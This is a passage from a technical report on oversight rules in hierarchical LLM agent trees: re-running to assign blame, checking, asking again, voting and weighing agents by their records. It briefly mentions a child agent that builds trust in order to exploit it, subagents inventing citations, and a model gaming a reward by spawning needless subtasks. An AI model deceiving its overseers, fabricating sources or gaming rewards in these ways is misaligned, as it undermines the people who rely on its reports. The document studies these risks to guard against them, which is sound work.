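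Re-running the tree is more reliable than reading its record. Canale and Soulis restore a failed run to the moment before a chosen step, replace that step, and let the same agent continue five times. They then do the same with the original step left in place and subtract that success rate from the rate with the replacement. The same method can distinguish between the possible faults in a tree.

| What the owner changes | Result after re-running | Likely fault |
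|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Root usually right | Chance |
| One subanswer, to the correct one | Root usually right | That child |
| The parent's instructions, so that it must use the subanswer it rejected | Root usually right | The override |
| Every subanswer, to the correct one, with the parent made to use them | Root still wrong | The combination step, or a missing subquestion |

The run with nothing changed is essential because failed tasks can succeed on a re-run without any repair. In one set-up that *MASIF* (2026) tested, 42.1 percent of them did. *CausalFlow* (2026) holds a step responsible if at least one of several replacements leads to success. If every re-run had a 42 percent chance of succeeding regardless of the replacement, at least one of five would succeed 93 percent of the time, and almost any step would be held responsible.

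Five re-runs are also too few to settle a single case. If the tree succeeds four times in five with the repair and once in five without it, a gap at least that large in the repair's favor would arise by chance about one time in ten. The owner needs to add up the results over many failures before they become informative.

When two subanswers are wrong, repairing them one at a time can misassign the blame. If the parent needs both to be right, repairing either one alone leaves the root wrong, so neither child seems responsible. In a majority vote of three with two wrong votes, repairing either one fixes the result, so each wrong child seems fully responsible. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) handles joint failures with Shapley values from game theory, which average the effect of each change over every possible order of the changes. Each wrong child then gets half of the blame. In a simulated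 failure that required two bad steps, the method gave those steps 0.44 and 0.45 and gave an irrelevant step almost nothing.

A model that traces failures well won't necessarily make a good parent. Canale and Soulis also asked five models to supervise runs in progress and replace at most one action, without knowing whether the run would fail. GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best at repairing failures afterwards but was the weakest supervisor. A parent's job is like the supervisor's, so the owner should judge it by the four outcomes rather than by how it explains past mistakes.

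### When nobody knows the correct answers

If correct answers are hard to get, the owner can collect them only for the questions where parent and child disagree, because r − c depends only on those questions, as shown earlier. Suppose each question has two options, and an expert checks 100 randomly chosen disagreements and finds the child right in 68. The child is then probably right in between 58 and 76 percent of all the disagreements, which is enough to favor always following the child over always overriding it. Estimating r itself requires a random sample of all the questions.

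Without an expert, the owner can ask the child the same question several times and see how often it gives the same answer. On BIRD, when at least four out of five attempts agreed, the answer was right 81.3 percent of the time, compared with 72.9 percent overall. But at least four attempts also agreed on more than half of the wrong answers. Repetition can't expose a mistake that the model makes every time. In Venkat and Anjali's example, a count of sites in one state returns 2 instead of 213 because the organisation stopped filling in the location column years ago.

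A second model that doesn't share those habits is more useful. On Spider, comparing the system's answers with one answer per question from another company's model helped tell right answers from wrong ones beyond what repetition had achieved.

The owner could also have a model grade the answers, as long as people check enough of the grades. Two annotators checked ten of Venkat and Anjali's grades and agreed with all ten, but a grader that was wrong a quarter of the time would pass that test about once in 18 tries.

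## Rules between full deference and free override: checking, asking again, voting and training

A parent that doubts a subanswer can check it, ask another child, take a vote or demand a source, instead of simply using the subanswer or replacing it with its own belief. These options matter most to a parent that knows less than its child but can still spot some of the child's mistakes.

### Asking again

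Suppose a child is right 90 percent of the time and the parent, working alone, is right 60 percent of the time. The parent checks each subanswer and rejects only those in which it can state a fault, such as a wrong last digit. This check rejects half of the wrong answers and 5 percent of the right ones.

Out of 1,000 subanswers, the check passes 855 right ones and 50 wrong ones. It rejects the other 95, of which 45 are right. If the parent replaces those 95 with its own answers, 57 of the replacements will be right, and overall accuracy will be about 0.91. If the parent instead asks a new child that hasn't seen the rejected answer, about 86 will be right, and overall accuracy will be 0.94.

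Replacements help only if they are right more often than the answers they replace. Here 47 percent of the rejected answers were right, so a parent with 60 percent accuracy gains a little by substituting its own answers. A parent with 45 percent accuracy would do better to keep the rejected answers.

Let d be the share of wrong answers that the check rejects, and f the share of right answers that it rejects. If a fresh child is as reliable as the first and errs independently, asking again raises accuracy by

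r × (1 − r) × (d − f)

Here the gain is 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.45, or about 0.04. It is positive whenever the check rejects wrong answers at a higher rate than right ones. This parent could reject almost half of the right answers and still gain by asking again, though it would make many unnecessary calls. If it substituted its own answers instead, it would lose accuracy once it rejected more than about 8 percent of the right ones.

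Asking repeatedly adds little. If the parent also checks each replacement and keeps asking until an answer passes, accuracy rises only to 0.945, because the check misses half of the wrong answers. Improving the check helps more, because if it caught 80 percent of wrong answers, asking again only once would raise accuracy to 0.97.

Asking again helps less when the child's errors are correlated. If half of its errors come from questions that every copy always gets wrong, asking again gives 0.92 instead of 0.94. If all of its errors are like that, asking again gives 0.90, the same as never checking, because each fresh copy repeats the mistake that the check caught. The parent's own answers would still give 0.91, provided the parent's errors are independent of the child's.

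A weaker but different model can therefore be a better second child than another copy of the first. When the copies share half of their errors, a worker with independent errors would need to be right only 70 percent of the time to match the second copy.

### How good the checks are

Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, measured how well ten language-model agents check their own work on command-line tasks. Other models read the record of each run to find the agent's first complete solution and what the agent concluded from its later checks of it. The researchers then rebuilt the computer's state as of that first solution and ran the official test.

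The agents checked their work in 99.5 percent of cases, but they caught only 61.4 percent of the wrong solutions and passed 90.3 percent of the right ones. When a check reported an error, the solution was wrong 92.7 percent of the time.

As in the *MedPhysBench* example, that last figure would be lower in a good tree, where wrong answers are rarer. The rates imply that about a third of the first solutions were right. If the child were right 90 percent of the time, only about 41 percent of the answers rejected by the same checks would be wrong. Replacing the rejected answers with a fresh child's would still raise accuracy from 90 percent to about 95 percent, but replacing them with those of a parent that is right 60 percent of the time would leave accuracy almost unchanged.

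The chance that a passing solution is right also depends on the child. In this experiment, only 51.5 percent of passing solutions were right, but for the 90 percent child about 95 percent would be.

After detecting an error, the agents repaired it 49.4 percent of the time on average, ranging from 23.7 to 75.7 percent across models. Their first attempts succeeded one time in three, which suggests that knowing the fault helps, but Luo and colleagues didn't compare repairs with fresh attempts at the same tasks. A sensible compromise is to give the fresh child the fault as a requirement ("the answer must end in 7") without showing it the rejected answer.

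Telling the same child that its answer is wrong is riskier, because the child may abandon a correct answer. In the conformity experiment on 23 models described earlier, models abandoned 71 percent of their correct answers to questions without answer options when told that their peers disagreed. If a child did the same when wrongly told that its answer was wrong, and corrected 49 percent of its real mistakes, accuracy in the example at the start of this section would be about 0.89, slightly worse than with no check. The two rates come from different experiments, so this calculation only illustrates how false alarms can cancel the benefit of repairs.

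The tree's software also has to enforce the check, because models often adopt answers they have rejected. It should run the check in a separate context and give the parent only the subanswers that pass.

### Writing the criteria before the answer arrives

If a parent sets its criteria after reading a child's answer, it may fit them to that answer. *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2026) prevents this by making the parent list what the child has to achieve, with a weight for each item, when it delegates the subtask. The system then freezes the list, and after the child finishes, a separate call to the same model scores the child's work against it. Work that doesn't complete the subtask scores zero. Otherwise, the score is the weighted average over the criteria.

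The researchers used these scores to choose between two attempts at each selection point in the tree. In a set of text games that require coordination, this raised their trained model's success rate from 65.1 to 67.5 percent. The rate without selection varied by about 3.5 points between runs, so this improvement could be due to chance. The improvement was larger on the hardest games, where success rose from 22.9 to 29.0 percent.

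Without the special training, the same model gained nothing from its own scores (its success rate was 16.8 percent before and 16.6 after). When Kimi K3, a much stronger model, did the scoring instead, the success rate rose only to 18.0 percent. The untrained model solved none of the hard games, so the scorer had only failures to choose between on those games.

These results come from one model with 4 billion parameters, and the comparisons test who writes and applies the criteria, not when, so they don't establish that writing criteria early improves a parent's judgments. The main reasons to write them early are that it takes only one short piece of text and removes an obvious opportunity for bias. In an earlier test, training with criteria written for each subtask also produced a higher success rate than training with one general list (72.3 versus 67.8 percent).

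### Doubt as a reason to ask

Overriding only when the parent's confidence is above a threshold uses the least compute of the selective rules because it needs no further calls. As shown earlier, though, it can backfire if the parent is overconfident.

The parent can use its own belief more safely by treating a disagreement as a reason to check the child's answer. On a yes-or-no question with independent errors, a parent with 60 percent accuracy disagrees with 60 percent of wrong subanswers and 40 percent of right ones, so its belief is a poor but useful check. If it asks a fresh child whenever it disagrees and takes the new answer, accuracy rises from the child's 0.90 to 0.918.

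For the earlier pair with r at 0.80 and c at 0.65, the same rule gives 0.848. That is slightly better than the 0.845 the parent reached by overriding only on questions where it was 95 percent accurate, and the parent doesn't have to know which questions those are. But the parent has to ask again on 41 of every 100 questions, and it loses the gain if the second child shares all of the first one's errors.

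### Voting until one answer leads

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest demonstration of voting. Its system, MAKER, solved the Towers of Hanoi with 20 disks. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for 20 disks takes 1,048,575 moves.

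Each call to the model makes a single move. The worker sees the current position, the previous move and a strategy, and returns the next move with the position that results. The system asks several workers for the same move and keeps asking until one answer has k more votes than any other. If each vote is right with probability p, and every wrong vote goes to the same alternative, the right answer wins with probability

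1 ÷ (1 + ((1 − p) ÷ p)ᵏ)

A worker that errs once in 1,000 moves has practically no chance of finishing the puzzle alone. If a move must lead by two votes to be accepted, the chance of a perfect solution is about 35 percent, and with a lead of three it is 99.9 percent. A puzzle a thousand times as long would need a lead of only four. Meyerson and colleagues required a lead of three when they tested GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, and it completed all the moves without an error.

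Voting works only if the right answer is more common than any single wrong one. If there are two possible answers and each vote is right less than half the time, more votes make the result worse. The workers' errors also have to be largely independent. In a trial that ran 10,000 random moves twice, no move went wrong both times. But in the full puzzle, the first two votes were both wrong on more moves than independence would predict, and one move took 18 rounds to settle.

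The researchers reduced these shared errors by discarding suspicious answers before counting votes. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10 percent of the time, compared with about 0.1 percent for shorter ones. Bad formatting was also a sign of confusion, and using software to repair badly formatted answers instead of discarding them let through more shared errors. A parent can make these checks without knowing anything about the right answer.

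Voting suits short answers. MAKER counts two answers as the same only if they match exactly, and the more moves each worker makes, the less often its answers match another's. The expected cost therefore grows exponentially with the number of moves per call. If children return written reports, another worker has to judge which reports agree, and that worker can also make mistakes.

The puzzle is also an unusually favorable test case. Its moves form a chain, not a branching tree, and the researchers supplied the strategy, so the workers only had to carry it out. In preliminary work on multiplying large numbers, the researchers had workers vote on how to split the problem, and they describe the results as promising.

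The table compares the rules for yes-or-no questions, with the 90 percent child and the 60 percent parent. The parent's errors are independent of the children's in every case, and the check is from the first example.

| Rule | Children's errors independent | Half of errors shared | All errors shared | Average calls to a child |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always follow | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.900 | 1.0 |
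| Check, then use the parent's own answer | 0.912 | 0.912 | 0.912 | 1.0 |
| Ask again when the parent disagrees | 0.918 | 0.909 | 0.900 | 1.4 |
| Check, then ask a fresh child | 0.941 | 0.921 | 0.900 | 1.1 |
| Majority of three | 0.972 | 0.942 | 0.900 | 3.0 |
| Vote until one answer leads by two | 0.988 | 0.947 | 0.900 | 2.4 |

Voting gives the highest accuracy unless the children share all their errors. Voting until one answer leads by two is more accurate than taking a majority of three, and it uses fewer calls because it stops if the first two children agree and makes more calls only if they disagree. When calls are expensive, checking and asking again is the better choice, since it achieves almost half the accuracy gain from voting with a tenth of an extra call per question, plus the check.

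### Weighing children by their records

An equal vote can be less accurate than the best child alone when some children are better than others. Suppose one child is right 90 percent of the time and two are right 60 percent of the time, independently. Their majority is right only 79 percent of the time. Under Bayes' rule, the best child's answer has odds of nine to one and each of the others' answers has odds of 1.5 to one. The two weaker children's combined odds are only 2.25 to one, so when both disagree with the best child, the parent should still follow the best child and report 80 percent confidence.

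Trained systems don't seem to combine answers this way. In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, Zhang (2026) reviewed 84 works selected up to May 2026 and found none with a combiner, such as a Bayesian one, that explicitly models how uncertain each subagent's claims are. The survey discusses two trained methods for combining results, and both have a language model summarise the results, which Zhang calls "lossy and uncalibrated". Zhang also found no method that trains a system to decide when to stop asking. The collection isn't exhaustive, so such methods may exist.

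Even without exact weights, a parent can learn from its children's records. Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Context Learning*, had a model read its peers' answers to five earlier questions and write a profile of how reliable each peer was. The model was then given the new question and the peers' answers to it, with the profile in place of the history. The separation matters because a model that sees everything at once tends to ignore the history and rely on how convincing the current answers look.

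On difficult science questions, Qwen 3-4B, a small model, scored 55.0 percent alone. It scored 42.5 percent with the answers of four peers but no history, and 70.0 percent with profiles. GPT-5.2, a much stronger model, went from 90.0 to 95.0 percent with profiles, but the test had only 40 questions, so its gain was two questions.

Gemini 3 Flash did worse with profiles, falling from 92.5 to 85.0 percent. Its strongest peer was also Gemini 3 Flash, and Zhou and colleagues suggest that a model learns little from a peer with the same knowledge and habits. A parent and child that run on the same model also share their knowledge and habits.

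A parent that relies on records can be misled when a child's behaviour changes. When the researchers reversed the peers' behaviour, so that the one with the good record was wrong, Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy fell by more than 40 percent. A child that built up trust in order to exploit it would do the same damage. A good record is a reason to follow a child on ordinary questions, but the parent should still check the answers that would do most harm if wrong.

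### Requiring sources

If a subanswer depends on a document, the parent can ask for the document and read the relevant part. In *SearchSwarm*, Lan, Chen and colleagues (2026) built this into a web-research system whose main agent sends subtasks to copies of the same model. Each copy has to give a web address for every important conclusion. The main agent itself decides which line of inquiry to pursue and which report to believe when two conflict.

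The main agent appears to use the addresses. On GAIA, a test of general assistant tasks, 26.4 percent of its tool calls opened a page and only 11.1 percent ran a search. The researchers say this is because it tends to follow the links in its subagents' reports to verify their conclusions. It therefore still does some of the reading that delegation was supposed to save.

It is less clear how much the citations improve accuracy. On 200 difficult search questions, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 47.7 without subagents, 50.0 when it could call them, and 57.7 with the full set of instructions. Those instructions also encouraged delegation and required better briefings for subagents, so the citations may account for little of the improvement.

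Citations can also be invented, and Lan and colleagues had to remove runs that contained them from their training data. A real source may not support the claim, as in the kangaroo example. A parent that sees an address without opening the page may become more confident for no good reason, and opening the page won't help if the page itself is wrong.

### Leaving a disagreement open

Sometimes a parent doesn't need to settle a disagreement between two subanswers because both lead to the same conclusion, as with subanswers that give a pouch's depth as 12 and 14 inches. The parent should work out the conclusion under each subanswer before asking for a third.

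If the conclusion changes, the parent can return both versions to the worker above, with its confidence in each and the reason they differ. That worker may have a fact that shows which version is right.

When parents pass disagreements up, the number of combinations grows quickly with depth. A parent with three subanswers, each in two versions, has eight combinations to consider. If it and its two siblings each passed up all eight, the next worker would have 512. Many would lead to the same conclusion, but the worker would still have to find out which ones. It is therefore best to pass up only the few disagreements that affect the answer and that the parent has no good way to resolve. Every parent might also avoid a difficult decision and leave it to the root, which has the least time to examine each detail.

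The case for this rule is theoretical. The sensor networks and cascades described earlier show why a verdict alone loses information, but they don't show that language models would use two conflicting answers well.

### Training the parent

The owner can reward the parent for good results and let it learn when to rely on its children, instead of imposing a rule. *Recursive Agent Optimization* trains a single model to do the work at every node. Each node's reward depends on whether it completed its own task, with an optional bonus for the share of its children that completed theirs.

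The trained trees did better than single agents trained on the same tasks. In a crafting game, the tree succeeded on 88 percent of hard problems and the single agent on 20 percent. On research questions that required several searches in sequence, the tree scored 40 percent and the single agent 24 percent, but the tree took about 18 times as long on questions that both answered correctly.

Rewarding each node for its own success gives a parent a reason to correct a child's mistake. The bonus for successful children doesn't, because it stays the same whatever the parent does with their results. A badly designed bonus can also do harm. When the bonus was based on the number of successful children instead of the share, the model started many subagents on easy, unnecessary tasks, and its success rate eventually collapsed.

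Training on final results can teach a parent to defer too much. Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5-3B on mathematics problems with two peers, one always right and the other always wrong. With the peers' final answers in view, the model scored 73.0 percent. When both peers were wrong, it scored 5.4 percent, compared with 64.9 percent for the same model trained without peers. Since one peer had always been right in training, the model had never needed to reject both. A parent's training should therefore include questions that all its children get wrong, in roughly the proportion the tree will encounter.

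A parent should likewise practice checking on the kinds of mistakes it will actually see. Luo and colleagues had a weaker model produce a first solution, then had a stronger model take over to check and repair it. They trained the weaker model only on the stronger one's part of the successful runs. This raised scores by 9.7 to 16.9 points across three models, 4.5 to 8.6 points more than training on runs that the stronger model had completed alone. For a similar reason, Lan and colleagues collected some of their training runs from a strong main agent with weaker subagents, whose unreliable reports forced it to verify more carefully.

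Self-assessment needs an outside standard during training. In the text games, Lyu and colleagues raised success from 51.1 to 60.3 percent by training the model to write criteria that ranked known successes above known failures. In the crafting game, adding a reward for criteria just for spreading the scores out lowered success from 74.8 to 65.8 percent. Such criteria can give two attempts very different scores and still rank the wrong one higher.

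All these improvements are in task scores, so they could come from better splitting, better work by the children, or better decisions about when to override. To tell these apart, the owner needs the four counts described earlier, taken both before and after training.

### Choosing a rule

Several of the conditions below can hold at once, and the rules can often be combined. "Experiment" means that someone has tested the rule or something close to it, though seldom in a full decomposition tree.

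| Condition | Recommended rule | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| r is above c, and the parent has no check and no way to recognise its strong questions | Follow the child | Theory |
| c is above r on a recognisable kind of question, and the parent is calibrated there | Override on those questions only | Theory; experiments show that overconfidence is common |
| r is above c, and a check rejects wrong answers more often than right ones | Reject on a stated fault and ask a fresh child, preferably on a different model | Theory for the gain; experiment for how well agents check |
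| The parent has only a vague doubt, and calls are cheap | Ask again instead of overriding | Theory |
| Answers are short, the right one is the most common, and errors are mostly independent | Vote until one answer leads | Theory and experiment, on one puzzle |
| The tree is deep, and every subanswer has to be right | Vote or check at every level, starting with the leaves | Theory; experiment on a long chain |
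| Calls are expensive | Ask again only if a check fails and the subanswer could change the conclusion | Theory |
| Children differ in reliability, and their past answers are available | Judge their records before reading the new answers, then give the better ones more weight | Experiment for using records, on small tests; theory for the weights |
| The subanswer depends on a document | Require the source and open it when the answer matters | Experiment, but without isolating the effect of sources |
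| The parent can't resolve a disagreement that changes the conclusion | Pass both versions up with the reasons | Theory |
| Parent and children share most of their errors | Use a different model, a tool or a source; otherwise follow, and report lower confidence | Theory; experiments show that models accept their own usual mistakes |
| The owner can verify results and afford training | Train the parent, and include cases in which every child is wrong | Experiment for training, mostly on small models; the advice about cases is an inference |
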